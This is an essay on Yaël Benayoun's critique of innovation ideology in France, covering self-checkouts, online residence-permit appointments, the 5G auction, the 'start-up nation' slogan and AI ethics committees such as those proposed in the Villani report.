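# Yaël Benayoun's critique of innovation ideology, the "start-up nation" and AI ethics charters

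## Who is Yaël Benayoun, and what does she argue?

Yaël Benayoun is a French critic of technology policy who trained as a political theorist and co-founded Le Mouton numérique ("the digital sheep"), a collective that debates the politics of digital technology. She and Irénée Régnauld, another co-founder, wrote *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technologies everywhere, democracy nowhere"; FYP Éditions, 2020). The subtitle calls for technological choices to become everyone's business, which sums up her position well. She argues that new machines and software determine who gets what and how people live, but that governments and companies present them as progress that nobody can stop or as technical matters for specialists.

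Benayoun's targets are mostly French. One is the "start-up nation", Emmanuel Macron's slogan for a country organised around technology start-ups and their methods. Another is the ethics charter, a list of principles that an organisation adopts voluntarily, usually with no outside body to enforce it. She argues that both take the place of a debate that citizens should have had.

Benayoun, Régnauld and the other founders presented Le Mouton numérique to the public in 2017. In a manifesto in their brochure that year, they made a fairly mild demand for a reasoned debate on digital innovations.

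The same few people write under several signatures, so it is easy to credit Benayoun with things she never said. The brochure is a collective text with no named author, and Benayoun and Régnauld wrote the 2020 book together. Régnauld's solo work is not evidence of what Benayoun thinks. It includes the blog *Mais où va le Web*, which he has run since 2014, and *La sommation technologique* (2026), a book about "technofascism" in France and the troubles of technology criticism.

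Benayoun gave her own views in a round table at the Fonda, a French think tank for the voluntary sector. The other speakers were Valérie Comblez, who works for a federation of social centres in Picardy, and Pierre-Antoine Marti, a futures researcher. The moderator wrote the published account, Benayoun, Comblez and Marti's *Numérisation de la société*, and Benayoun read it over before it appeared. It is undated, but 2023 is a reasonable guess because Marti mentions Bard, a name that Google dropped for its chatbot in early 2024.

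The book, *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part*, has three parts. Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2020), a network engineer whose review has the same title, found the first part the easiest and agreed with it most. In it, Benayoun and Régnauld collect examples of the claim that nobody can oppose technical progress. Bortzmeyer calls such talk anti-political as well as anti-democratic, because the people who use it pretend that there is nothing to discuss. In the second part, Benayoun and Régnauld examine the answers that critics of a technology usually get, including "ethical tech", and find them inadequate. This part also contains their longest discussion of 5G, the mobile network standard that France was arguing over that year.

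The last part is about democratic alternatives. Benayoun and Régnauld favour citizens' conferences, in which a panel of citizens hears experts on a question and then makes recommendations, and they close with five accounts of citizens who deliberated on technical subjects. As Bortzmeyer reads them, they want citizens to be able to accept one technology, hesitate over another and reject a third, after asking whether each would strengthen democracy or authoritarian tendencies.

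### The argument in steps

At the Fonda Benayoun argued through examples. Put in order, the reasoning she shares with Régnauld goes like this:

1. A technology favours some interests and some ways of living over others.
2. So when a technology spreads, somebody has chosen it, or has chosen the form it takes.
3. In a democracy, choices of that kind should be open to debate.
4. Certain ways of talking about technology keep the debate from starting.

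The opening claim concerns how particular designs favour some social arrangements over others, not technology as such. In a review for Books & Ideas (2026), Stanislas Deprez reports Adeline Barbin's observation that manufacturers design home washing machines around the needs of nuclear families. Such a machine suits a society in which each household does its own laundry. People who shared a laundry room would want a different kind of machine, and probably fewer of them. The design can favour one arrangement over the other without anyone having planned it. Barbin's larger example is the industrial machinery of the nineteenth century, which set the pace of work and needed specialists to maintain it, so that workers became operators with little room for initiative.

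Benayoun considers the interests of people other than users, including those who may never own the devices that affect them. She reminded the Fonda audience that digital services depend on physical infrastructure. Workers mine and refine the minerals for batteries and processors in poor conditions and for low pay, and the extraction uses large quantities of water and pollutes it.

The claim that somebody chooses contradicts technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. But Bortzmeyer complains that Benayoun and Régnauld themselves sometimes write as if a given technology would have given consequences on its own, which can depoliticise the debate as much as the slogans they attack. He gives the example of cars, which did not spread by themselves, because people decided to dismantle railway lines in their favour.

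This is a fair hit, I would say, were a critic's own voice allowed here; put impersonally, the tension is real. 

[Correction: the two lines above, from "This is a fair hit", break the third-person rule and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

The objection has force because the more firmly a critic insists that a machine produces a way of living, the smaller the role left for the people who decided to install it.

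Benayoun's wording at the Fonda gives less ground for the complaint, because she talked mainly about actors. She used the example of supermarket self-checkouts, which she said the French business press covered widely from 2018, presenting them as inevitable and as relief from a cashier's hard job. She said the machines already existed and spread because supermarkets, in a very competitive trade, were responding to Amazon's launch of a shop without staff. In her view, the job stayed as hard or got harder, since cashiers now stand all day watching six machines while customers no longer greet them. She offered no figures for any of this, and the motive she gives the supermarkets is her interpretation. Her question about who decides the norms of use doesn't depend on that motive. She answered that manufacturers mostly decide them, according to the state of the market.

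The last step is called depoliticisation, which means presenting a choice between interests and values as a technical matter or a necessity, so that nobody debates it. The self-checkout story is an example of a choice presented as a necessity. Benayoun also objects to the French habit of using the singular noun *le numérique* ("the digital") for the internet, artificial intelligence, office software and government websites together. She says only that this causes confusion, but it also has a political effect, because people who are presented with "the digital" as a single thing can be for or against it but have trouble asking for one part without another.

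French writers call the wider current *technocritique*, which criticises the supposed neutrality of technology and the habit of equating technical with social progress. The label is broad enough that ritimo (2025), a French network for international solidarity, counts the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's essay "Code Is Law" as a major text, because Lessig compares choices about software with choices about legislation. The label does not imply hostility to computers. Benayoun credits digital networks with helping #MeToo and Black Lives Matter to organise, and with opening activism to disabled people who found marches and meetings difficult.

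The demand for public debate is the step in Benayoun's argument that most needs defence. Many choices favour some interests over others without anyone thinking the public should deliberate on them, and a supermarket's choice of tills may be one. This objection mostly doesn't apply when the state makes the choice and people's legal rights depend on the result, as in Benayoun's example from the immigration system.

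### Residence permits in Seine-Saint-Denis

Foreigners who live in France renew their residence permits through the prefecture, the state's office in each department. In Seine-Saint-Denis, just north-east of Paris, they have had to book their appointments online. According to Benayoun, the prefecture puts only 100 appointments a month on the website. People who find none take repeated screenshots to prove that they tried.

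The conversation at the Fonda had started with digital skills. Comblez cited the national statistics office's figure that 15.4% of the population in 2021 lacked basic digital skills or did not use the internet, and described a scheme for 66 employees in 48 social centres to help residents. Benayoun replied that people often think about digital technology in terms of skills, but that the obligation to be connected is also "un choix politique" (a political choice).

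If 300 people need an appointment in a month when the prefecture offers only 100, then 200 will go without, even if all 300 have been taught to use the website perfectly. Training may change who gets an appointment, which matters a great deal to someone who cannot use a computer, but it cannot add appointments. Their number depends on how many officials the prefecture employs and what work it gives them. Ministers and members of parliament decide much of that when they set budgets.

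La Cimade, an association that supports migrants, reports in *La dématérialisation* (2024) that people who cannot get a renewal appointment in time may lose their right to stay, their job and their social protection. Like Benayoun, it argues that the problem goes well beyond a digital divide, and that online procedures hide political choices about how prefectures receive people and how much money and staff prefectures get. The writer of a foreword in *Revue NEC*, a magazine that a state agency hosts, goes further and argues that the administration's own failures now create the irregular situations it denounces.

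Official answers show the framing Benayoun has in mind. In one reply on the Assemblée nationale's website, the government acknowledged that online procedures could create difficulties for isolated and vulnerable people. It pointed to 325 "digital points" in prefectures and sub-prefectures, where a mediator helps with the forms, and to a telephone service that had grown from 48 advisers in early 2017 to the equivalent of 261. These measures help people use the website but don't add any appointments.

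Even critics can slip into technical language. In *Dématérialisation des services publics*, a written question to the interior minister, Stéphane Peu (2022) complained of recurrent "malfunctions" on the Seine-Saint-Denis platform, which he had been warning the government about for five years. Calling the problem a malfunction implies that engineers should repair it, but a website that correctly shows no free appointments is working as intended.

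Three other deputies, Faucillon, K/Bidi and Rimane, used *Amendement n° II-CL79* to the 2024 budget bill to ask the government for a report on what a real alternative to online permit applications would cost. They granted that online procedures were a great advance for many people, but argued that these procedures masked a chronic shortage of staff in prefectures. The amendment failed. The deputies had asked only for a report, not for more staff, but it would have given parliament a specific cost to debate.

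This evidence supports Benayoun on the failures and the shortage of staff, but its sources are not neutral, since La Cimade campaigns for migrants and all four deputies belonged to the same communist-led group. It does not confirm her figure of 100, for which she gave no source and which may cover only one kind of appointment. She also called the situation a policy of restricting access to rights, which suggests intent, but a government that simply underfunds its prefectures would produce the same empty calendar. Her argument about depoliticisation does not depend on intent, because underfunding is also a choice, and offering computer help in response leaves that choice out of the discussion.

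It is less clear how much the technology itself contributes, since a prefecture could ration paper tickets at the door just as tightly. The most likely difference is that neighbours and journalists can see a queue on the pavement, while a failed search for an appointment leaves no trace except the applicant's screenshots.

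## How does talk of inevitable innovation close a debate?

When prefectures run short of appointments, the government avoids a debate about the shortage by offering people help with the website. A government or a company can also avoid a debate by saying that the technology is coming anyway, so there is nothing to decide. Four such remarks recur in France: nobody can stop progress, the country is falling behind, people must adapt, and opponents want to go backwards.

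People who say that nobody can stop progress assume that a new technology is an improvement and that it will spread whatever anyone decides. Bortzmeyer (2020), in *À propos du débat sur la 5G*, attacked both assumptions seven months before he reviewed Benayoun and Régnauld's book. A new technique can be a step back, he wrote, and no law of nature makes its deployment certain. Laboratories work on what is fashionable and what somebody will fund. Deployment needs heavy investment, so somebody has to make a difficult decision. Science fiction writers promised flying cars and nuclear-powered aircraft, and neither became common. Talk of unstoppable progress leaves no room for Bortzmeyer's closing question of who had decided to deploy 5G, and in whose interest.

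Confident forecasts can help to bring about what they describe. Loute (2026), in *Critique de l'éthique au futur*, treats technological promises as strategies for attracting money and steering public policy. In an interview with the magazine Alternatives Économiques (2020), Régnauld called forecasts of growing mobile data use close to self-fulfilling prophecies. Operators build 5G because of these forecasts, and the extra capacity makes it easy to watch sharper video on a phone, so people use more data. He didn't say how much of the growth would have happened anyway, so his example doesn't show how much the forecasts contributed.

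The talk of national delay is harder to dismiss, because countries do adopt technologies at different speeds. But as Bortzmeyer points out in his review, if France can fall behind, it seems that progress can be stopped. He adds, with regret, that copyright holders managed to stop it in the case of peer-to-peer file sharing. A defender could reply that technology advances worldwide and that one country can only choose to be early or late. That reply makes it consistent to say both that progress can't be stopped and that France is falling behind, but it also concedes that France has a choice. The important question is then how much France would lose by being late, which will differ from one technology to the next.

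The sociologist Dominique Boullier, in *Quelle 5G ?*, calls this fear "la tyrannie du retard" (the tyranny of delay) and says it keeps governments from working out what France could gain. Even a country that really is behind can harm itself by rushing to catch up. Olivier Ezratty, who writes in favour of start-ups, thinks France does lag in places. But in the 2017 Opinions Libres blog essay *La France, Startup République de l'IA ?*, he warned that French plans to catch up in digital technology had tended to come too late, when the market was largely settled. He compared them with the French textile industry of the early nineteenth century, which invested out of step with the English, who supplied most of its weaving machines. Many firms went bankrupt in the overproduction crises that followed.

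Telling people to adapt treats the technology as fixed and society as what must change, which leaves out the option of changing the technology to suit people. Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques that clichés like this make people feel they have their backs to the wall. He gave the example of the claim that 5G would bring factories back to France. Bringing industry back is a political choice, he said, and making it depend on a mobile network is technological determinism. Benayoun complained at the Fonda that citizens are brought in only once the services are already online, which leaves them little to do except adapt.

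Accusing critics of wanting to go backwards makes sense only if technology can develop in just one direction, so that anyone who rejects the next step must want to return to the past. That assumption excludes people who would like fibre-optic cable before 5G, or 5G a year later. It makes it hard even to ask which version of a technology the country should have, and how soon.

### The start-up nation

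The phrase "start-up nation" comes from *Start-up Nation*, a 2009 book about Israel by Dan Senor and Saul Singer. Opinions Libres lists Estonia, Ukraine and Romania among the countries that later adopted the label. French ministers were courting start-ups before Macron became president. Early in 2017 Axelle Lemaire, the minister for digital affairs under François Hollande, announced a visa for foreign entrepreneurs and investors. Macron made the slogan part of his presidential campaign that year.

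In *France's Start-Up Nation Is a Neoliberal Hell*, the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji told the podcast host Paris Marx (2024) that the "start-up nation" slogan meant two things. France was to attract foreign investment in technology, and the state was to work like a start-up, with talk of agility, scaling up and smaller budgets. She regards the second part as an attack on the welfare state. She also says that the government paid consulting firms large sums to put public services online, and that more people then lost access to them.

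A start-up spends investors' money to grow fast. Its backers accept many failures because a few large successes pay for the rest. This makes sense for investors, who can write off a failed company, but not for a prefecture, which is still responsible for the people who fail to get an appointment. The business model also brings its own measures of success. In 2019 the government introduced the Next40, an annual selection of forty promising start-ups, which it chose largely by the money they had raised and their revenue. Macron later spoke of a "unicorn nation", a unicorn being a start-up worth at least a billion dollars. With targets like these, ministers can debate whether France has enough such companies without asking what purpose the companies serve.

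Benayoun did not mention the "start-up nation" slogan at the Fonda. Her closest remark was that manufacturers set the norms of use, and a government that judges itself by start-ups' success has little reason to object to that. Hadjadji attacks the slogan directly, but she openly opposes Macron and said she had no figures on whether the policy had brought in investment. In Opinions Libres, Ezratty is more favourable. He wants the state to support training, research and entrepreneurship in general and to stop managing young industries from above, and he even proposes a "Startup République". That programme doesn't prevent citizens from debating a particular technology, but a problem arises when a minister answers their objections by citing the national goal.

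### Self-checkouts and competition

In Benayoun's self-checkout example, the machines are sold as both inevitable and a relief for cashiers. These arguments fit poorly together, because if the machines were bound to come, nobody needed to show that they helped anyone. People can at least check the claim about relief, and in doing so they may think of other remedies, such as better seats, shorter shifts or more staff. Benayoun also said that manufacturers spend heavily to make their devices desirable, which they would have little reason to do if the devices were certain to spread.

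Her own explanation was competition from Amazon, and competition can be a real reason as well as an excuse. If one chain cuts its wage bill with machines, a rival that keeps its cashiers has higher costs and may lose customers. The rival's manager can truthfully say that there was no choice. Parliament still has a choice, however. It could require every chain to keep some staffed tills, and then no chain would be at a disadvantage to another for obeying.

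Competitive pressure is a real constraint when whoever waits loses something that is hard to win back and cannot get the others to wait too. Technologies that cross borders often meet both conditions. *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), a journal issue from the Belgian economic research group Gresea, includes an interview with Maxime Fournes of Pause AI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence. Fournes is a critic of the companies concerned, but he takes the pressure as seriously as they do. He says that without international coordination, whoever regulates is at a disadvantage. He treats this as a problem that governments can solve, and concludes that they need a treaty.

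### 5G in 2020

Boullier thinks the French debate over 5G went wrong because hardly anyone distinguished between the techniques it combines. He describes three frequency bands. The 700 MHz band has a long range and improves somewhat on 4G. The 3.5 GHz band carries more data over shorter distances, so operators need more antennas. The 26 GHz band has very short delays, which matter for connected machines. The 2020 auction covered only the 3.5 GHz band, but according to Boullier, promoters were advertising the performance of the 26 GHz band, which the state meant to sell later.

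The Citizens' Convention for the Climate brought together 150 people, drawn by lot, to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. In June 2020 it proposed a moratorium on 5G until experts had assessed its effects on health and the climate. The left-wing deputy François Ruffin, in *La 5G coûte que coûte, au mépris de la démocratie ?*, a written question to the prime minister, said the proposal had won 98% of the vote. He also quoted the members as wanting a comparison with fibre "avant et non après" (before and not after) the award of licences.

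Macron met the members on 29 June. According to Ruffin, Macron promised to take up all their proposals except three, which did not include the moratorium. In the Assemblée nationale's *Propositions de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, Émilie Chalas, a deputy from Macron's party, described a weaker promise to pass 146 proposals on to the government and parliament. Two days after the meeting, the minister responsible for industry confirmed that the auction would go ahead on schedule.

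Some of the people who wanted to wait were not opposed to technology. Ruffin lists the ministers then in charge of ecology and health, who asked the prime minister to wait until the national health agency reported in early 2021. He also quotes Martin Bouygues, whose group owns one of the four mobile operators, as saying that 5G was far from mature and that avoiding a public debate would be a serious mistake. Telecoms firms wanted more time to work on fibre and 4G, according to The Connexion's *France to push on with 5G sale despite attacks*. They had commercial reasons, since a later auction also meant paying later.

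On 13 September nearly 70 left-wing and green politicians called for a moratorium on 5G. The next day Macron told start-up founders at the Élysée that he heard many voices in favour of "going back to the oil lamp", and that he did not believe "the Amish model" could solve today's ecological problems, as The Local reported. The convention had only asked the government to wait for a study. Cyrille Dalmont (2020), in *How 5G can help restore our sovereignty*, also objected to the simplification and suspected a political calculation.

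Some opponents of 5G had arguments that deserved little respect. In *Déploiement de la 5G*, the computer scientist Marceau Coupechoux (2020) recalled that people in Britain had burned phone masts that spring, some of them in the scientifically baseless belief that 5G spread Covid-19. With his joke, Macron grouped the convention's members with these opponents. Régnauld warned in Alternatives Économiques that such contempt would only bring the president more burned masts.

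In that interview, Régnauld mainly complained that the state had chosen a technology before anyone had asked what kind of society people wanted. It had imposed 5G from above, he said, without consulting citizens or local politicians. He suggested starting from a goal France had already adopted, cutting its carbon dioxide emissions to a sixth by 2050, and then asking whether and how 5G would help. He also thought it had become almost forbidden to ask what would happen if France did without 5G, although societies do set limits on other technologies, such as cloning.

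The government's replies varied in quality. Agnès Pannier-Runacher, a junior economy minister, told Ruffin in the Assemblée nationale that the convention had recommended an environmental and health assessment, and that the government was carrying one out. She did not mention that the convention's members had asked for the results first.

Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, made a better case in September 2020. In an exchange published by the Assemblée nationale as *Déploiement de la 5G*, he told the left-wing deputy Clémentine Autain that he was ready for a scientific debate, citing decades of studies and average exposure a hundred times below the legal limits. This is a good answer about health, but measurements of radio waves cannot settle whether faster mobile internet justifies the energy it uses. Autain had just quoted the head of Bouygues Telecom, who expected operators'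 energy use to rise markedly after the first year.

O then argued on economic grounds that it was absurd to want industry back in France without 5G, when 100 million Chinese people had it and twelve European countries had put it on sale. This repeats the argument from delay but adds a claim that people can test. Boullier answers that no French company made the equipment, which came from Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia. France's stake therefore lay in the factories that might use 5G, and the automated logistics they supposedly wanted were still experimental, in one or two Chinese ports. Since France would not be first in any case, he wanted Europe to write demanding specifications for a second wave. He cites the European data protection rules in force since 2018, which frightened the industry at first and then became a reference worldwide.

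The comparison is only partly reassuring, because companies accepted the data rules to gain access to the whole European market, and France alone has less to bargain with. Boullier himself warns that a country can also move too late, after the winner has taken everything. Still, the dispute in September 2020 was over a wait of about six months, and the state could have made all four operators wait equally. O did not say what France would lose by waiting.

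The auction opened on 29 September and raised nearly €3 billion. The regulator, Arcep, issued the licences on 12 November (Arcep, 2021), and operators launched their first 5G offers by the end of the year, before the health agency had reported. Ruffin's question lapsed unanswered when the parliament's term ended in June 2022. Lille declared a local moratorium until the health agency reported, and Nantes declared one for the length of a citizens' debate. Three groups that had helped prepare the Nantes debate, Livre Blanc pour le Climat, Résistance 5G and les Shifters 44 (2021), judged that it was not meeting its stated aims.

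Bortzmeyer found Benayoun and Régnauld's treatment of 5G disappointing. He says they rightly set the health argument aside but do not seriously discuss the other arguments. He also disputes their view that 5G is a major subject for the whole of society, which he notes is also what its promoters say. If he is right, Benayoun and Régnauld had accepted part of the promoters' case.

### Is technology autonomous?

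Bortzmeyer also objects that Benayoun and Régnauld group very different struggles together. Amazon warehouse workers, he says, are fighting exploitation and would do so even if their employer sold something else. Uber drivers who want recognition as employees have little in common with people who refuse Linky, the French smart electricity meter. The objection is serious because Benayoun and Régnauld want to make choices visible, and an "anti-tech" label hides what each group is asking for.

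Le Mouton numérique came close to conceding this in its interview with Gresea, which is attributed to the collective, not to Benayoun. It said that struggles "against" technology have had several fronts, sometimes at odds with one another. The Luddites fought over working conditions, while defenders of internet freedom fought over public debate, at times alongside the big technology companies. The collective thinks it useful to connect these struggles today, without claiming that they are all the same.

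The collective also gave a fuller answer to Bortzmeyer's charge that the book sometimes treats technology as an independent agent. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul held that technology generates its own development. The collective rejects this view because it would rule out democratic control from the start and treat capitalism as mere background. It says case studies show that technology spreads through standards, political and industrial choices, and class interests. By the same reasoning, "AI" is not what displaces workers.

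The collective doesn't always keep to this. Later in the interview it says that as long as present power structures last, new technical structures will appear and impose themselves to maintain those power structures. This makes capitalism, rather than machines, the source of the inevitability, and again leaves little for a citizens' conference to decide.

Its more useful point is that how far a technology determines what people do depends on the periods of negotiation in which somebody makes a choice and sometimes locks it in. The collective thinks it is still possible to turn back afterwards, but with 5G that soon became expensive. In June 2020 the state could have postponed the auction and lost little more than some months. By the end of the year it had sold the licences, and the operators were signing up customers. The claim that nobody could stop 5G was false when the convention met,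 but it came closer to being true with each month of deployment.

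## Do ethics committees and charters open the debate or replace it?

Macron mocked the people who wanted France to wait for a study of 5G. A government or company can also answer its critics politely, by treating their objections as ethical questions. Benayoun and Régnauld distrust that answer too. According to Bortzmeyer's account of this part of their book, every company now claims to be ethical, including those with vile practices, and "ethical" discussion is often a smokescreen because people argue endlessly about one detail as if the rest of the project were fine.

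People who ask how to deploy a system acceptably have already assumed that it will be deployed. Their answers may be sincere and even useful, such as keeping less data or explaining decisions better, but they don't include deciding not to deploy it.

One of the book's examples is advertising screens that collect data about passers-by. According to Bortzmeyer, people debated whether this tracking was ethical and complied with data protection law. That let them avoid the more basic question of whether to install screens that use electricity and grab the attention of people who didn't ask for them. Bortzmeyer would also debate whether advertising in general is useful.

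The privacy debate did have results. In 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, refused to let the advertising company JCDecaux count passers-by at La Défense, a business district outside Paris, by picking up signals from their phones. The highest administrative court upheld the refusal in 2017. The ruling protected people's data, but JCDecaux could comply without removing any panels. It is harder to show that the privacy debate crowded out the wider question of whether cities should have advertising panels at all. Grenoble's city council had already raised that question in 2014, when it decided not to renew its contract for street advertising panels.

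The other example comes from driverless cars. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. With cars, the puzzle is whom the software should endanger when it can't avoid a crash. Bortzmeyer agrees that this is a distraction, but complains that Benayoun and Régnauld themselves give it far more attention than it deserves. Human drivers don't face the problem, he argues, because just before an accident they rarely have enough reliable information to weigh one life against another. A car may know more and calculate faster, but it too will seldom face such a tidy dilemma. Meanwhile, the questions raised by using cars at all go undiscussed. Critics find it hard not to add to the distraction, since even attacking the puzzle at length keeps people talking about it.

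### The Villani report

In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to advise him on a French and European strategy for AI. French AI policy still builds on the report that Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) delivered six months later. Bortzmeyer doesn't mention the report in his account of Benayoun and Régnauld's book, so applying their argument to it is an inference.

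Much of the report is about industry and research. Villani and his colleagues wanted France to concentrate on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. They recommended sharing more data, building a supercomputer for researchers and at least doubling their starting salaries. They also wanted public bodies, which spend nearly €70 billion a year on purchases, to buy more innovative products.

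After people in the priority sectors complained about heavy regulation and slow decisions, the Villani report proposed "innovation sandboxes", where companies could test AI in real conditions while the state temporarily relaxed some rules and helped them follow the others. A company would submit a single application and could go ahead if the authorities had not replied within three months, on the principle "silence vaut acceptation" (silence means acceptance). Foreigners who apply for a residence permit face the opposite rule, under which four months without a reply from the prefecture counts as a refusal.

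Yet Villani and his colleagues anticipated much of Benayoun's criticism. They explicitly reject technological determinism and blame California's dominance for the idea that only one path exists. They write that the speed of deployment must not prevent a political discussion of France's goals and whether they are justified. They also call for "la politisation des enjeux liés à la technologie" (the politicisation of issues related to technology), which is close to what Benayoun wants.

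Their ethics chapter also goes well beyond a charter. They define ethics as the space between what AI makes possible and what the law permits, which allows for refusing something that is both possible and legal. They want sworn public experts to audit algorithms and suggest requiring developers to assess the risk of discrimination. They would also let victims of data misuse win compensation through group lawsuits. At the time, such lawsuits could only stop the misuse.

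But they justify these safeguards partly by the needs of deployment. In the long run, they write, people will accept AI only if someone can explain its decisions, and public distrust could hold back its development if France is slow to deal with discrimination. They ask whether some decisions should stay with fallible humans, but postpone the answer. They want France to help write international rules on autonomous weapons without giving up advanced capabilities beforehand.

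Villani's team did consult the public. They thank thousands of citizens for contributing, and the association Parlement & Citoyens for building an online platform. But Philippe had asked for a strategy, so contributors could more easily influence what kind of AI policy France would have than whether it should make AI a priority.

Villani presented interim findings to Parliament's science office in December 2017 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2017). He presented the finished report on 5 April 2018, at a joint meeting with the economic affairs committee (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). A week earlier, on 29 March, Macron had announced a national AI strategy with €1.5 billion of public money. The political discussion of goals that Villani wanted could therefore only influence a strategy already under way.

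Some critics thought the goals themselves were too narrow, an objection that no audit of an algorithm could settle. Chatonsky, in *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*, complains that the report contains no public policy for art and overvalues business. He argues that people who want measurable results from AI will end up turning human beings into measurable results.

### The committee France got

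Villani and his colleagues wanted a national committee on digital ethics, modelled on the bioethics committee France has had since 1983. It would organise public debate. Its members could include ordinary citizens who would help set its agenda, and other citizens would be able to refer questions to it.

They also expected its opinions to help resolve dilemmas such as those of driverless cars, and cited a German commission as a model. But that commission had concluded that nobody could standardise genuine dilemmas between one life and another. The report treats the subject more sharply in a short story by Anne-Caroline Paucot about a couple expecting two babies. Before they can subscribe to a driverless car service, they must answer a questionnaire about whom the car should kill. One of them calls it stupid. The other explains that insurers use it to shift responsibility for accidents from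 companies to passengers.

The government began with something smaller than Villani had proposed, a national pilot committee on digital ethics that first met in December 2019 under the bioethics committee. Its 27 members were mostly specialists, including computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers. The prime minister first assigned them chatbots, driverless vehicles and AI in medical diagnosis. Companies were already developing all three, so it was natural to ask under what conditions people should use them. A decree of May 2024 replaced the pilot with a permanent committee, whose opinions are still only advisory.

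Members of the pilot committee saw it as a continuation of CERNA, a commission in which French computing researchers had studied the ethics of their own work. They also discussed whether the principles of bioethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly) would suit digital technology. On this account, they were helping researchers and politicians think and did not aim to decide for them. That is a fair defence against the charge that they usurped a democratic choice, but it doesn't explain where citizens were supposed to make that choice.

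In bioethics, ethical debate does not always assume that a technique will be deployed. French law forbids some techniques outright, including human cloning. Since 2011, the bioethics committee has had to organise public debates with panels of citizens before the government reforms the law on such questions. Parliament can then vote against a technique. Members of the digital committee can also recommend a refusal, but they have no regular vote to prepare, so nobody has to consider it.

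Voluntary guides are even further from a vote. In 2018 Cigref, an association of large organisations that use digital technology, and Syntec Numérique, which represented software and consulting firms, published a joint guide to digital ethics. The two groups say that the subject goes far beyond the hypothetical dilemmas of driverless cars, and mention biased tools, environmental effects and the professional conduct of designers. They also welcome Villani's proposal for a committee.

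The industry's guide is therefore consistent with Bortzmeyer's view of the trolley problem. Its mention of environmental effects even comes close to the question of whether a system is needed, since the surest way to avoid a system's energy use is not to build it. But a company can ignore the guide, and it decides how to weigh the environment against a sale without involving the people who live beside the data centre.

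### Is it ethics washing?

"Ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible while avoiding binding rules or a change of course. Ben Wagner helped establish the term in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He argued that companies and governments were treating ethics as the easy alternative to regulation, and proposed conditions that a serious ethics initiative should meet. These conditions include outside participation, independent oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a clear statement of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law.

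The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), as a member of the expert group that drafted the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Industry members objected to the term, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best text of their kind in the world.

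Benayoun and Régnauld's argument overlaps with the accusation of ethics washing but doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. An ethics committee may work hard, reach good conclusions and change how a company behaves without the public ever discussing whether it wants the product. Ethics washing is also harder to prove, because it requires some evidence that the ethical work serves to avoid something else. Metzinger had such evidence, since he saw colleagues remove the red lines. Villani's report proposes new legal duties, so the label fits it poorly.

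The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) thinks the backlash has gone too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, she argues that companies which use ethics as decoration and critics who dismiss it altogether both wrongly reduce it to what companies and their advisory boards do with it. In her view, moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons and can be used to question a company's whole project, including the decision to have an ethics board.

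She is right about what ethics can be, and critics of technology make ethical arguments themselves, such as the objection that advertising screens capture the attention of people who never agreed to it. But she is defending moral reasoning, while Benayoun and Régnauld are mostly criticising institutions. A philosopher on a company's board can think about anything, but may only get answers to the questions on the agenda. Whoever writes the agenda therefore strongly influences whether ethics opens a debate or replaces it.

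### French strategy since 2023

The next major French report had an even more economic starting point. It came from a commission on AI that the prime minister set up in September 2023, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Its members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Cédric O, who as a minister had called it absurd to want industry back without 5G, was also a member. By then he advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

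Aghion and Bouverot presented their conclusions to parliament two weeks after giving them to Macron. The chair of the hearing at the Assemblée nationale noted that an employers' conference had discussed the report that same morning and had highlighted the amount of investment France would need to "prendre le tournant de l'IA" (make the turn to AI). Their commission did want to involve the public. Its first recommendation was to create the conditions for people to define together how AI should fit into society and daily life, but this assumes that AI will have a place in both.

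Later in 2024, parliament's science office looked back on the six years since Villani's report. Its first vice-president, Pierre Henriet, warned in the Assemblée nationale against "fanatisme technologique" (technological fanaticism) and asked for a political dimension to the subject. Renaissance Numérique (2024) reports that local authorities called for public debate on AI before any general deployment.

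At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in data centres, most of it private. In Le Monde, Piquard (2025) pointed out that this clashed with the summit's message that AI should be "frugal". The plan looked more like a race for power with the United States and China. Data centres were already causing arguments about the capacity of the electricity grid around Paris and in Marseille, where the city had considered a moratorium on new ones. There, the risk of not having enough electricity for everyone had raised the question of whether to build them.

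Critics of the summit attacked both the AI race and the reassurances about AI's risks. Boullier (2025), in *Sommet IA : la nécessaire sécession européenne à base de sémantique*, rejected efforts to catch up on an imaginary delay, arguing that large language models are only a passing stage in the history of AI. He wanted Europe to develop a different kind of system that would give people more control over its meanings. Hiatus, a coalition of French organisations, objected to the deployment of AI itself. It complains in *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025) that promoters present AI as bound to bring progress as long as "certain risks" are taken into account. This is very close to the mechanism Benayoun and Régnauld describe, although the manifesto is more about risk management than ethics.

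The organisers did give citizens a place. Before the summit, two official advisory councils held a morning of discussion, and the Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne* describes its aim as making sure that AI does not develop without citizens. Later that year the government replaced the Conseil national du numérique with the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. According to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the new council advises the government and informs public debate. It lists Guillaume Poupard and Anne Bouverot as its two chairs. Bouverot knows the subject well, but she now helps inform public debate about an investment that the commission she led had recommended.

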